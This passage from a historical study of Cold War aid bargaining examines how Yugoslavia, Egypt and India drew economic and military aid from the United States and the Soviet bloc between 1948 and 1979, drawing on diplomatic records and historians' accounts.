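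The officials wanted Yugoslavia to invest less in its favourite industrial projects, and they had some leverage because they could supervise how it spent their money. But they warned against pressing so hard that they endangered the regime they were trying to save. In July 1952 the three governments attached economic limits to the next round of aid. According to a record in the Truman Library, the Yugoslav ambassador told the State Department that Belgrade's first reaction had been to reject the document outright. The aid continued, and Igrutinović puts the joint programme's total at just over $600 million, most of it food, by the time it closed in 1955.

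The State Department had first planned on $55 million in aid for the fiscal year 1953. In *The Officer in Charge of Balkan Affairs (Campbell) to George W. Lawson*, Campbell (1951) supported $100 million, because Yugoslavia was importing more for its army than expected and because Britain and France might not be able to provide their share.

### Arms from NATO members

The Korean War made Yugoslavia's defence urgent. After a Soviet-backed army invaded South Korea in June 1950, Yugoslavia, surrounded by hostile neighbours that Moscow was rearming, looked like a possible next target. American analysts never established that Stalin meant to attack. In March 1951 they concluded that they could not tell whether the Kremlin had decided to do so, a conclusion quoted in the CIA's *Estimate of the Probability of an Invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951* (1951). The CIA's *NIE-29*, a working paper for the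 same estimate, contains the more reassuring judgement that Moscow would not run grave risks of a world war solely to remove Tito. In May the Intelligence Advisory Committee, in *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), found no new evidence of a decision but thought the satellite armies had become better able to attack without warning.

An exit threat normally starts with the client, but here the Americans seem to have raised the subject of arms first. At a dinner in Washington on 22 November 1950, according to an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records, officials suggested military assistance to Vladimir Velebit, a Yugoslav deputy minister who had come to ask the World Bank for money. Velebit had no authority to discuss it, so he went home to consult and was back by 29 December with a detailed list of requests. The suggestion can't have been a complete surprise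 in Belgrade. In July a Yugoslav diplomat had told John Foster Dulles, then on a mission for the State Department, that the country was short of ammunition and aircraft.

The Yugoslavs gave Britain a list too. Gifford (1951) reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Gifford) to the Secretary of State* that the British proposed that the three Western governments consider it together, to avoid the danger of the Yugoslavs "playing one against the other". The British embassy then passed the list to the Americans, apparently without the Yugoslavs knowing. London was worried about competition between Western donors, which they, as allies, found fairly easy to stop. The joint committee they set up in April was generous in one respect, since its members, according to the State Department's account, were not to ask whether the Yugoslav requests were justified.

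In negotiations at the Pentagon in May and June 1951, Koča Popović, the chief of the Yugoslav general staff, asked for about $80 million in equipment. On 13 June he signed for a first batch worth about $30 million. Yugoslavia hesitated over how joining the regular American military aid programme would look, but it joined later that year and accepted a mission of about 30 American officers to oversee the equipment. Over the next few years it received jet fighters, Patton tanks and howitzers.

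### The Balkan Pact and Trieste

Tito wanted Western protection without joining the Western alliance. In September 1952 he told the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, that he was surprised the West had not responded to his readiness for military talks, as Allen (1952) reported in *The Ambassador in Yugoslavia (Allen) to the Department of State*. When the talks took place, he made clear he had no interest in joining NATO. The part of Yugoslavia NATO most wanted held was the Ljubljana gap, the shortest route for a Soviet army from Hungary into northern Italy, but Tito never agreed to plan his defences around it.

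The compromise was the Balkan Pact with Greece and Turkey, both of which had joined NATO in 1952. The three countries signed a friendship treaty in 1953 and a mutual defence agreement in 1954, worded to keep the promise to defend Yugoslavia separate from NATO's own guarantee. The pact still brought the United States considerable benefits. According to Laković and Tasić, it strengthened NATO's southern flank and denied Soviet troops access to the Adriatic and northern Italy.

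Trieste was the obstacle to closer ties. Yugoslavia and Italy had been in an armed standoff over the territory since October 1953. *Murphy's Mission to Belgrade, September 1954* reports that in May 1954 an American representative assured a Yugoslav diplomat that the United States did not link economic aid to political acts. By September Washington was linking the two. The State Department briefed its envoy, Robert Murphy, to use "the screw and the carrot", and the carrot included three years of wheat. Yugoslavia had just had another bad harvest. Murphy also carried a letter in which President Eisenhower asked Tito for a final gesture on the border and mentioned that Murphy would look sympathetically at Yugoslavia's economic troubles.

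Tito settled the Trieste dispute in October, leaving the city to Italy. The following month, the Americans bargained hard with his delegation over food. The delegation secured 425,000 tons of wheat and $10 million of cotton. Yugoslav officials, who had conceded Trieste before the amount of aid was final, complained that they had expected the United States to be more generous after the settlement. The episode is one of the clearer cases of aid conditions working on a state that the United States was determined not to lose.

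### Khrushchev's reconciliation

Stalin's death in March 1953 removed most of the invasion threat, and for the first time since 1948 the Soviet government wanted Tito back. Khrushchev came to Belgrade in May 1955, more or less apologised, and signed a declaration on relations between the two states that greatly pleased his hosts. The National Security Council (1958) later judged that Khrushchev regarded the split as one of Stalin's major failures. It thought Moscow ultimately wanted control of Yugoslavia but would accept, for the time being, a neutral country whose army and territory the United States could not use. These are American guesses about Soviet motives, but if they are right, Tito's Western connections made him more valuable to Moscow and were partly responsible for the apology.

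American officials were uneasy but did not panic. Tito told Murphy in September 1955, and Dulles in November, that he would not rejoin the Soviet bloc. Soon afterwards, Washington released 300,000 tons of wheat and agreed to a food package of just over $101 million for the fiscal year. In June 1956 Tito spent nearly three weeks in the Soviet Union, and the State Department's *Intelligence Brief* described him as a "would-be middleman between opposing blocs". The visit looked like betrayal in Congress, where the Senate Republican leader, William Knowland, demanded a "searching reappraisal" of policy, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Moves In Congress To Halt Aid*.

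Tito used the comparison to his advantage. According to a British diplomatic file described by History Commons, he said he preferred the Soviet method of generous low-interest credits to American grants. But he was careful about how far he went. Another State Department *Editorial Note* records that in October 1957 Dulles's staff heard that Yugoslavia meant to recognise communist East Germany but was holding back because of its aid talks with the United States. American aid delayed recognition, but Yugoslavia went ahead that month anyway. Time reported that the State Department was "reappraising" the whole aid programme.

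Each time Tito took a position that annoyed Congress, deliveries of American military aid slowed or stopped, with public statements that embarrassed him in front of Moscow and other neutral governments. His officers also disliked American inspections. In December 1957 Yugoslavia asked to end the military grant programme, giving up undelivered equipment worth $64 million and another 153 jets worth about $40 million. In *U.S. Policy and Assistance Programs Toward Yugoslavia*, Rusk (1962) reported to President Kennedy that Yugoslavia had turned down Soviet MiG fighters and, from 1959, bought 278 American jets. Soviet weapons became its main modern equipment only in the 1960s.

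After a new ideological quarrel with Yugoslavia in 1958, Moscow backed away from loans it had already announced. In March of that year, Yugoslavia had asked the new American Development Loan Fund to finance $130 million of projects. By July it had raised the request to about $200 million, and by 1961 the fund had allocated it $117 million.

### What the United States paid

In 1957 *Time* put American aid to Yugoslavia since 1948 at more than $1.5 billion. National Security Council figures from early 1958 support this total if one counts all the aid Washington had programmed, but Washington had delivered or spent only about $1.4 billion by then. *Time*'s earlier article *Come Back, Little Tito* put military aid alone at nearly $1 billion, which is much too high.

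| American aid since the split, in millions of dollars | Economic | Military | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed by early 1958 (National Security Council) | 783 | 773 | 1,556 |
| Delivered or spent by then (National Security Council) | 695 | about 709 | about 1,404 |
| Fiscal years 1949 to 1961 (Rusk) | about 1,300 | about 700 | about 2,000 |

These sums overstate what the aid cost the United States. Rusk's review classed $1.7 billion of the $2 billion as surplus crops and excess military equipment, and most of the weapons were obsolescent by NATO standards. The department argued that Washington should judge the policy against its real cost, which by this count was about $300 million. That figure is probably too low, since even surplus tanks and wheat have some value, but the low cost helps explain why three administrations kept aiding Yugoslavia even though Tito often insulted them.

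### Did Tito threaten to go back?

American officials did fear that Tito would choose to return to the Soviet bloc. In the policy statement of September 1949, they wanted to avoid any rebuff that might influence him "to make his peace with Moscow". But most of the early documents focus on the danger that he would fall. Cannon did not believe a reconciliation was possible, and Acheson worried that the boycott would ruin Tito and let the Cominform replace him. The London report also starts with the harm that a "collapse of the Tito regime" would do to the West. Even Rusk's department, looking back, wrote that without American policy Yugoslavia might have been "forced back into the Bloc".

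In the first phase, Washington helped Tito mainly because it valued his survival outside the Soviet bloc in itself. Aid started when Moscow was offering him nothing, and arms came when Moscow was most hostile. This counts as leverage in the sense used here, because by refusing Tito the United States would have lost something it badly wanted, and it would hardly have armed a communist dictatorship without a Soviet rival. But his leverage came from weakness, much as Bourguiba's did in Tunisia, and he often got well below what he asked for. The help he got was unusually free of political conditions, since any demand harsh enough to change his regime might also have brought it down.

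After 1955 Tito had a real alternative to Western support, and American reasoning changed accordingly. The National Security Council listed avoiding "undue economic dependence on the Soviet Bloc" as a main purpose of aid. For the same reason, it wanted to keep selling him weapons, but it would re-examine its programmes if he took large amounts of Soviet arms. The State Department warned in 1962 that if the West refused to sell, the Yugoslavs might buy weapons wherever they could. Tito's outside option therefore gave him leverage, though the American fear was that he would buy from Moscow, a much smaller step than rejoining the bloc.

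It is hard to show that the Soviet offers increased American aid. Under the auction model, American aid should have fallen when Moscow withdrew its credits in 1958. But comparing Rusk's total with the National Security Council's suggests that economic aid rose, from an average of under $80 million a year in the previous decade to about $170 million a year, or roughly $500 million in total, over the next three fiscal years. Some of the rise reflects a difference in counting, because Rusk included loans and charitable relief that the earlier total seems to omit, and the Development Loan Fund was new. Still, there is no sign that aid fell. The case looks more like Meyer and Wesseler's model, in which one superpower's payments depend little on the other's.

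American threats didn't accomplish much either. After Tito's 1956 visit to Moscow, the CIA's *Yugoslavia's International Position* predicted that if he expected to lose American aid, he might make some gestures but would probably not change his basic policy. Lees's *Keeping Tito Afloat* (1997) shows that Eisenhower and Dulles tried hardest to use him as a "wedge" to loosen Moscow's hold on Eastern Europe. By the end of 1958 they had given this up and settled for his staying outside the Soviet orbit. At home Tito kept the one-party state but had abandoned forced collectivisation and given factories more autonomy. Rusk's department credited these changes partly to American food, while Igrutinović links them more to the party's need to distinguish itself from Moscow.

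Kennedy, angry at Tito's speeches at the Belgrade summit, stopped aid in September 1961 and resumed it within weeks on a smaller scale. Rusk recommended cutting technical assistance from a planned $2.8 million to at most $750,000 and limiting new loans to $20 million, with Yugoslavia relying on ordinary lenders from then on. The cuts were partly a reprimand, but the State Department had also concluded that Yugoslavia's ties to the West were so well established that there appeared to be "no road back to the bloc", and it no longer saw a reason to spend as much to prevent a return.

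## Egypt from the Czech arms deal to Camp David, 1955–1979

Egypt turned to Moscow to reduce Western influence, whereas Yugoslavia had taken Western help to stay out of the Soviet bloc. British troops were still stationed along the Suez Canal when army officers overthrew King Farouk in July 1952. By 1954 Nasser had removed Egypt's first president, General Muhammad Naguib. Egypt had lost a war to Israel in 1948, and the officers badly wanted modern weapons.

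### Looking for a seller

Egypt's leaders preferred Western arms. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Laron 2007) uses Czech and Russian documents to trace their search for arms back to the 1940s. Britain and the United States would sell in quantity only if Egypt joined an anti-Soviet defence pact, which Egyptian public opinion would not accept. Egyptian leaders offered secret commitments instead, but both governments rejected the offer. In late 1952 Naguib even offered to join the pact in exchange for aid. Two Egyptian officers went to Washington in January 1953 to discuss arms and came home with nothing.

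The Egyptians also approached the Soviet bloc, whose officials suspected a trick. A power that thinks it is being used to get better terms from its rival may decline to make an offer. When an Egyptian company asked for tanks and planes in 1951, Soviet ministers told Stalin that the Egyptians probably just wanted to put pressure on the British. In 1953 the Soviet ambassador thought Naguib was hoping for a Soviet refusal, which would justify a deal with the West. A Czech official dismissed an Egyptian delegation's tour of Eastern Europe that winter as a propaganda trip.

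*The Soviet Union and Egypt, 1947-1955* (Ginat 1991) argues that Soviet-bloc arms were reaching Egypt as early as 1948. The Czech records Laron cites show that Egypt bought weapons in 1946–47, probably rifles and other small arms, but that deliveries stopped in 1948 and that from 1951 Prague gave a new excuse each year for not supplying more.

Khrushchev was more willing to sell. In July 1954 the Soviet ambassador, Daniil Solod, told Nasser that Moscow was ready in principle to discuss arms. Nasser noted this but did not act on it for eight months, because he thought the canal and Egypt's standing among the Arabs would eventually lead the Americans to accept his terms.

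Two events early in 1955 changed Nasser's mind. Turkey and Iraq formed the alliance that became the Baghdad Pact, which gave the West a substitute for Egypt. Then on 28 February an Israeli raid on Gaza killed more than thirty Egyptian soldiers. Nasser tried to negotiate a rival Arab alliance. Two days after the talks collapsed in April, an Egyptian official asked the Soviet military attaché about weapons.

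Nasser made one more approach to Washington that summer, for about $27 million of equipment. The Americans agreed in principle and priced the list, but Nasser said he was short of dollars and asked to pay in Egyptian pounds. Laron calls these "mock negotiations" and says Nasser carried them on because his fellow officers had insisted on a last attempt. Henry Byroade, the American ambassador, gave a different account in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*, sent in June 1956. He wrote that Nasser had looked until September 1955 for American terms that would let him refuse the Soviets, but failed because Washington would not help with the financing unless he moved towards a settlement with Israel. Saleh Salem, one of Nasser's ministers, later said that Nasser had used the Soviet offer to try for a better American one and that the Americans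 thought he was bluffing. Washington could have tested Nasser's intentions at fairly low cost by accepting Egyptian pounds, as it already did for wheat.

### The arms deal and its price

Egypt signed the arms agreement in Prague on 12 September 1955, and Nasser announced it on 27 September. Czechoslovakia was the official seller, but most of the weapons were Soviet, including MiG fighters, Ilyushin bombers and tanks. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between the Soviet Ambassador in Egypt D.S. Solod* (1955) records that Nasser was pleased to have to pay only a fifth of the price in sterling. Egypt would pay most of the rest in cotton over twelve years.

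Estimates of the deal's value vary widely. Taterová (2022), in *Czechoslovak-Egyptian Relations at the Onset of the Cold War*, puts it at 398 million Czechoslovak crowns, or about $55 million at the official exchange rate. The Center for Israel Education's *Nasser and Naguib* gives more than $83 million, and the Historical Dictionary of Israel's *Czechoslovakian-Egyptian Arms Deal* gives about $320 million. The higher figures may include later contracts or be based on Western prices for the weapons. Taterová's figure is probably the best guide to what Egypt first agreed to pay.

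Nasser bargained with Moscow as well. On 15 September he told Solod that Byroade had shown him a list of over a hundred types of American weapons, which Egypt could have free if it joined a Western defence pact. Nasser had a reason to make the American offer sound generous, because he was then asking the Soviets for heavy tanks and submarines, which he did not get.

Nasser's aide Hassan Tuhamy had recommended a small purchase of Soviet arms that Egypt could use to extract American weapons and disown if Washington turned hostile. Nasser bought far more, which made it hard to go back to Western arms. But he had committed only his army's equipment to the Soviet bloc. Egypt could still seek economic help from both sides, and Nasser next asked for help building a dam.

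### The Western offer

The High Dam at Aswan would store the Nile's floodwater, irrigate new land and generate electricity for industry. Dulles had declined to help pay for it in July 1953. According to Sorby (2016), in *Príčiny znárodnenia Spoločnosti Suezského prieplavu* (a Slovak study of why Egypt nationalised the canal), the American position changed because the Soviets offered to finance the dam in October 1955. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, told the American ambassador on 21 October that the West had to prevent this. Dulles saw the dam as a way to tie Egypt to the West despite the arms deal. Washington's reversal, two years after it refused the same project, is one of the clearest concessions of the 1950s.

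According to Sorby's *The Great Powers and the Road Leading to the Suez Crisis* (2002), the United States offered Egypt $56 million and Britain offered $14 million in December 1955 for the first stage of the Aswan High Dam. The World Bank would lend $200 million, and the two governments would consider raising their own share to $200 million later. In return, Egypt had to give the dam priority over other projects, control inflation and take no other foreign loans without the World Bank's agreement. Nasser suspected that this last condition was meant to stop him buying more Soviet arms.

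American officials also hoped to use aid for the dam to secure peace between Egypt and Israel. Early in 1956, Eisenhower secretly sent a friend, Robert Anderson, to arrange this. Nasser would not hold direct talks, and the Israeli leader, David Ben-Gurion, would not negotiate through an intermediary. Sorby puts most of the blame for the failure on Ben-Gurion, but Eisenhower blamed Nasser. Meanwhile, Nasser had reached substantial agreement with the World Bank and sent London and Washington a list of proposed changes to their conditions, but he never got a reply.

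### Why Dulles withdrew it

By the end of March 1956 Eisenhower had approved a programme of pressure on Egypt that included delaying the dam. On 3 May, Dulles and his British counterpart, Selwyn Lloyd, agreed to let the project wither without giving Nasser grounds to blame the West.

Nasser made more enemies in Washington on 16 May by recognising communist China. He seems to have done it as insurance against a United Nations embargo on arms to the Middle East, which Khrushchev had told reporters in London that Moscow would welcome. If the superpowers stopped competing and agreed to one, Egypt would lose its supplier, but China was outside the UN and could ignore the embargo.

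In June the Soviet foreign minister, Dmitri Shepilov, visited Cairo. Byroade warned in the same telegram that the dam was following the pattern of the arms deal: Egypt had an urgent need, the West seemed indifferent and the Soviets were eager to help. But nobody in Washington knew what Shepilov had offered. In *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Near Eastern Affairs*, Allen passed on reports of a $400 million interest-free loan, repayable in cotton over sixty years, but also a British report that Shepilov had talked only in generalities.

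Then Egypt's ambassador, Ahmed Hussein, announced that he was returning to Washington to conclude the deal. According to a State Department record, Dulles told Eisenhower on 13 July that they had "sat tight" during Shepilov's visit, that no Russian proposal had followed and that the Egyptians were now back, ready to accept the original terms. Allen also speculated that Nasser had no Soviet offer and needed a Western commitment before his coming trip to Moscow. In a memorandum, he proposed telling Hussein privately that the United States could not proceed for now but might help later if Egypt cooperated. Someone wrote "Not approved" on the memorandum. On 19 July Dulles told Hussein that the United States was withdrawing its offer.

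Historians still disagree about why Dulles withdrew the offer to help finance the Aswan High Dam. *From development aid to geopolitical leverage* (2026), from the Third World Centre for Water Management, emphasises doubts about Egypt's economy and its lack of agreements with other Nile countries. The economic argument looks weak. In *Memorandum From the Acting Deputy Legal Adviser (Meeker)*, Herbert Hoover Jr., Dulles's former deputy, recalled that the World Bank's president had thought Egypt's finances little changed since December and had opposed withdrawal. Hoover added that the bank had not seen all the intelligence on what Egypt owed for Soviet arms.

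ADST, an American oral history project, describes another dispute, over whether Dulles acted out of temper or in obedience to Congress. Southern cotton growers, supporters of Israel and supporters of Nationalist China all opposed the dam, and the year's grant money had run out. These pressures made it very hard for Dulles to approve funding for the dam, but he could have taken Allen's softer course. Sorby's 2002 article treats Egypt's recognition of Communist China as decisive, although the decisions of March and early May came before it.

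Dulles most likely withdrew the offer to help fund the dam because he already wanted to punish Nasser, and the apparent lack of a Soviet offer made this look safe. A week after the withdrawal, Dulles (1956), in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, described it as "one facet of Near East planning", which fits the policy of pressure that Eisenhower had approved in March better than it fits a challenge to Moscow. Some writers do think Dulles was deliberately challenging Moscow to pay for the dam. A 1957 biography called the withdrawal a major Cold War gambit, and Time reported that journalists promptly asked Dulles about it. Dulles did tell Eisenhower that Nasser was bluffing about a Soviet offer.

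Allen also warned in his memorandum that paying for the dam would cause a "serious reaction" in Iraq, Turkey and Iran, which had joined the Western side and would see a neutral country rewarded for buying Soviet arms.

Nasser's threat to turn to the Soviet bloc worked in the autumn of 1955, when the West had just seen him carry out such a threat. It failed in July 1956 because Washington thought he had no alternative. By then he was hardly making a threat, since he had told Hussein to accept the West's financial conditions, though he apparently still expected a refusal. Dulles also misjudged how Moscow might respond. Byroade (1956), in *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*, reported that within a week the Soviet ambassador in Cairo was telling the press that his government would finance the dam if Egypt asked.

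### The canal pays, and then Moscow

Nasser also had an option that depended on neither superpower. On 26 July he nationalised the Suez Canal Company, which British and French shareholders largely owned, and said its revenue of about $100 million a year would pay for the dam. That autumn Israel, Britain and France invaded. Eisenhower forced Britain to stop by withholding support for the pound, and the Soviet Union threatened the invaders with rockets. Nasser kept the canal because both superpowers, for their own reasons, wanted the invaders out. But the United States had frozen Egyptian assets and suspended most of its aid to Egypt.

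The Soviet Union did not sign an agreement on building the Aswan Dam until 27 December 1958. The agreement, whose text is in the University of Exeter's *An Egyptian-Soviet Agreement about the Aswan Dam Construction* (1959), provided a loan of up to 400 million rubles for the first stage. It set the ruble at 0.222168 grams of gold, a quarter of the dollar's gold content, so the loan was worth up to $100 million.

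| | Western offer, December 1955 | Soviet agreement, December 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | $70 million from the two governments | Loan of up to $100 million |
| Later stages | $200 million World Bank loan, perhaps $130 million more from the two governments | A further loan of about $225 million, agreed in 1960 |
| Soviet repayment terms | – | Twelve annual instalments at 2.5 per cent interest, in Egyptian pounds that Moscow could spend on Egyptian goods or convert |
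| Main conditions | Limits on other projects and foreign borrowing, competitive bidding | Soviet equipment and technical management |

Egypt received somewhat less money than the West might have provided, and had to repay all of it. In exchange, it avoided outside control of its budget and remained free to borrow from anyone. It also kept some political freedom. Nasser jailed large numbers of Egyptian communists from the start of 1959 and quarrelled publicly with Khrushchev, but work on the dam went ahead. Taterová found the same pattern in Prague, where diplomats complained internally about the repression of communists while economic and military cooperation continued.

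### American wheat

The quarrel with Khrushchev made Washington more interested in Nasser, and American wheat sales resumed before Eisenhower left office. In October 1962 the Kennedy administration signed a three-year food agreement under PL 480 worth roughly $400 million. For a few years Egypt had Soviet weapons, a Soviet-financed dam and American food, probably the closest it came to the ideal of taking from both sides. Egypt received most of its PL 480 crops between 1959 and 1966.

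Kennedy hoped that Nasser would concentrate on development at home and have something to lose from adventures abroad. A three-year contract gave Egypt security but left Washington fewer occasions to ask for anything. Within weeks of the coup in Yemen in September 1962, Egyptian troops were fighting there against royalists backed by Saudi Arabia, an American friend. In November 1963 Congress passed an amendment to bar aid to countries preparing aggression against other recipients of American aid. Kennedy objected that month that threats from Congress seldom brought the results people hoped for, and gave the Aswan Dam as his example. Devpolicy's *Development, dams and dilemmas* (2023), which summarises the historian Robert Rakove's book on Kennedy, Johnson and the non-aligned states, quotes his objection.

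Lyndon Johnson was more willing to use food aid as pressure. Late in 1964 a crowd burned the American library in Cairo, and Nasser told Americans who disliked his policies to go and drink the sea. Johnson held back the last $37 million of wheat under the 1962 agreement. He released it in June 1965, after Egypt had stopped sending arms to rebels in the Congo, and then offered a six-month agreement worth $55 million instead of another three-year one. Moscow diverted about 300,000 tons of wheat to Egypt in 1965, so Nasser did not depend entirely on Johnson. After the short agreement ran out in mid-1966, Washington did not answer Nasser's request for another.

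Rakove concludes that the pressure on Egypt largely failed. It may have helped over the Congo, where Nasser had little at stake, but his army stayed in Yemen until Israel defeated Egypt in 1967. Johnson's experience also suggests that a patron can win small favours by supplying food regularly but loses this influence if it stops the supply altogether.

### Depending on Moscow after 1967

In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a morning and then captured the whole Sinai Peninsula. Nasser accused the United States of taking part in the attack and broke off diplomatic relations. He could no longer play the superpowers off against each other as he had in 1962, because the United States had no embassy in Cairo and was becoming Israel's main arms supplier.

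The Soviet Union replaced most of the weapons Egypt lost in the 1967 war within months. American government estimates put Soviet arms deliveries over the following decade at between $2 billion and $3 billion, much of it on credit. In return, Moscow got naval facilities at Alexandria and Port Said and airfields from which it could watch the American fleet. Soviet advisers worked with units throughout the Egyptian army. Egypt also took money from conservative monarchies that Nasser had recently been trying to overthrow. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya agreed to pay it about £95 million a year, partly to make up for the closure of the Suez Canal.

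Even then Nasser had some leverage. Israeli aircraft were bombing deep inside Egypt by January 1970, and he flew to Moscow to ask for air defences with Soviet crews. According to his confidant Mohamed Heikal, Leonid Brezhnev hesitated until Nasser said he would have to resign in favour of a president who could deal with the Americans. Moscow then sent missile batteries, fighter squadrons and more than 10,000 men. Heikal may have embellished the story, and the Soviet leaders had their own good reasons to avoid another Egyptian defeat, but the reported threat closely resembles Bourguiba's in Tunisia. The Soviet crews protected Egypt but left its air defence partly under foreign control.

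### Sadat sends the advisers home

Nasser died that September, and his successor, Anwar Sadat, was cautious at first. In May 1971 he arrested Ali Sabri, who had handled the final arms talks in 1955 and whom many regarded as Moscow's favourite. Later that month he reassured the Soviets by signing a friendship treaty. Sadat wanted weapons for an attack across the canal, but deliveries were slow, and détente gave the Soviet leaders another reason to avoid a Middle Eastern war.

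On 8 July 1972 Sadat told the Soviet ambassador that the Soviet military advisers had to leave Egypt. The usual estimate is that about 15,000 people left, though the historians Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue that Moscow had already arranged to bring many of them home. Sadat asked Washington for nothing beforehand. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that he could not understand why Sadat had not sought American concessions first, since the United States would have made them.

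Sadat expelled the Soviet advisers partly because he wanted a free hand to start a war. His officers also resented the advisers, and his Saudi backers had been urging him to remove them. He left the treaty with Moscow in force and let the Soviet navy keep its facilities, so the Soviets still had something to lose. Over the following months they sent more weapons, including Scud missiles, and Sadat gained more from this partial break than he had from a year and a half of requests.

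Sadat's expulsion of Soviet advisers won him almost nothing from the United States. In February 1973 he sent Hafez Ismail, who had led the Egyptian delegation to the Prague arms talks in 1955, to meet Kissinger secretly. Kissinger did not offer to pressure Israel. The United States had little reason to make concessions, because the advisers had already left and hardly anyone in Washington thought Egypt could fight.

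On 6 October 1973 Egyptian troops crossed the canal, using Soviet bridging equipment and protected by Soviet missiles. Moscow flew in supplies during the war, while Nixon flew arms to Israel and asked Congress for $2.2 billion to pay for them. By the ceasefire, Israeli forces had surrounded Egypt's Third Army, and Kissinger, now also secretary of state, made Israel let food and water through. For Sadat, this confirmed that Moscow could supply weapons but only Washington could persuade Israel to withdraw from the Sinai. He often said that the Americans held 99 per cent of the cards.

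### Changing patrons

Egypt restored relations with the United States in February 1974. American economic aid began at about $250 million in fiscal year 1975 and reached nearly $1 billion a year by 1976, before Sadat had gone to Jerusalem or signed a peace treaty. Washington was paying to help his shift toward the United States succeed. In January 1977 riots broke out when his government cut food subsidies, and he restored them within days. The United States then sped up its aid because American officials feared he would fall from power.

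The Soviet Union refused to reschedule Egypt's debts, usually estimated at $4 billion or more, and held back spare parts. Sadat cancelled the friendship treaty in March 1976 and then ended the Soviet navy's access to Egyptian ports. Changing suppliers then left him, for several years, with a large Soviet-equipped army that he could not properly maintain. India, which built MiGs under Soviet licence, would not sell him parts without Moscow's permission, China could send only a few engines, and the United States was slow to sell him combat aircraft.

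For fifteen months after July 1972, Sadat got Soviet arms by making Moscow fear that it would lose him. After the 1973 war, he replaced the Soviet Union with the United States as his patron, and his conduct from then on is hard to reconcile with an effort to keep both superpowers competing for Egypt. If he had wanted that competition, he would have wanted the Soviets to stay involved. In October 1977 President Carter agreed a joint statement with Moscow on a Middle East peace conference that the two superpowers would chair together. Sadat went to Jerusalem the next month, and by one common interpretation he did so partly to prevent the conference from giving Moscow a say in the settlement. He also had several other motives, including impatience and a weak economy.

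At Camp David in September 1978, Sadat and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, agreed on the outline of a peace, and they signed the treaty in Washington on 26 March 1979. Egypt would recover all of the Sinai by April 1982. The United States promised Egypt $1.8 billion over three years ($1.5 billion in military loans and $300 million in economic aid), on top of the roughly $1 billion a year it already provided. Israel's package was worth $3 billion.

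American aid to Egypt grew after Sadat changed sides, although the bargaining models suggest that a government loses leverage once it has done so. Sadat could still offer peace with Israel, which was valuable because no coalition of Arab states could realistically go to war with Israel without Egypt. Washington also wanted to keep the Soviets out of Egypt, so the superpower rivalry still affected how much aid Egypt received. But the aid now depended mainly on the treaty, and Sadat had little leverage over anything else. He could not get a firm commitment to Palestinian self-determination or a lasting halt to Israeli settlement in the West Bank. The Arab League suspended Egypt, and the Gulf states cut off the subsidies that had given him money from outside both superpowers.

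Nasser had fought America's friends in Yemen while importing American wheat, and had jailed communists while the Soviets built his dam. Sadat recovered the territory Nasser had lost, which was worth far more than wheat, but he gave up most of that freedom to act against his backers. Egypt also had to pay interest on the $1.5 billion in military loans, and its growing debt to the American government became a burden in the 1980s. Washington wrote off the military part in 1990–91.

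## India's aid from Moscow and Washington, 1955–1971

India, which had about 400 million people and an elected government, took large sums from both superpowers at once for about a decade. It never switched from one to the other, as Egypt eventually did. In its account of David Engerman's research, Brookings' *Aid wars* quotes the Polish economist Michal Kalecki calling India the "clever calf that suckles from two cows".

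Washington had attached conditions to its aid before the Soviet aid programme existed. In 1951, when famine threatened India, the Truman administration linked a shipment of wheat to a deal on Indian atomic materials. Nehru protested that this would strip India of its "self-respect", as Paul McGarr recounts in the roundtable by Raghavan and colleagues on Engerman's book.

### Three steel mills

India's second five-year plan, which began in 1956, gave priority to heavy industry, above all steel. The Estimates Committee of the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, found in its *Thirty-Third Report* (1959) that the government had first sought money for a mill from the United States and Britain, without success. In 1953 it turned to two West German firms, Krupp and Demag, which agreed to build one at Rourkela. The Soviet agreement for a mill at Bhilai followed in February 1955, and a British consortium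 signed for a third, at Durgapur, in October 1956. The Soviet offer may not have been what brought in the British, since the committee heard that the Durgapur talks were "in a sense" a continuation of a plan that an Indian company, Birla, had made with mainly British backing in 1954.

Indian officials were wary of Moscow. Amit Das Gupta, a reviewer in Raghavan and colleagues, writes that before Khrushchev and Bulganin arrived in late 1955, senior civil servants agreed to sign nothing, because Moscow would expect political concessions in return for any agreement. This caution led Indian officials to bargain carefully. Twenty-five experts reviewed the Soviet project report and eleven people toured Soviet steelworks, whereas a single official with no technical or legal adviser had negotiated the German agreement. The Lok Sabha Estimates Committee thought the Soviet negotiation had gone best.

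Moscow lent the money for the Bhilai steel plant at 2.5 per cent, repayable in twelve annual instalments in rupees or Indian goods. According to the Rajya Sabha (1956), the upper house of India's parliament, Moscow then offered another 500 million roubles (about $125 million) on similar terms. The Germans at first wanted full payment as each shipment left port. Americans preferred private industry, and while Khrushchev was touring India, the privately owned Tata company hired the American firm Kaiser Engineers for a $130 million expansion, Time's *Steel* reported.

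Rourkela and Bhilai soon became a public contest. The Germans lit Rourkela's blast furnace a day before the Soviets lit Bhilai's, but they had no equipment ready to process the iron, and the stoppages damaged parts of the plant. *Forging the Indian Steel Industry* (2024) argues that the Soviets did better because they used proven designs from the 1930s and trained Indians to run and extend the plant. Rourkela lost money until 1974. Das Gupta disagrees, pointing out that Rourkela was the more advanced mill and that Bhilai at first made little except railway track. Both accounts may be right, since Rourkela could make steel more efficiently while Bhilai was easier to operate and expand. Bhilai mattered for India's bargaining position because a large, working plant made Moscow's next offer believable.

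### The Western consortium

The plan cost more foreign currency than India had, and by 1958 the country's reserves looked likely to run out within the year. That August, the World Bank's president, Eugene Black, called India's main Western creditors to Washington. The World Bank's history of the group lists the United States, Britain, Canada, West Germany and Japan, and puts the shortfall they had to cover by March 1959 at $350 million.

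The United States, West Germany, Canada, Britain, Japan and the World Bank pledged India $375 million, according to Das Gupta's *Development by Consortia* (2009). The United States offered $100 million on soft terms, but restricted it to particular projects and American goods. West Germany offered $40 million on hard terms, as a cheque that India could spend at once, and Canada gave a grant of $17 million. That leaves $218 million from Britain, Japan and the World Bank. West Germany also postponed $160 million of India's payments for the Rourkela steel plant for three years.

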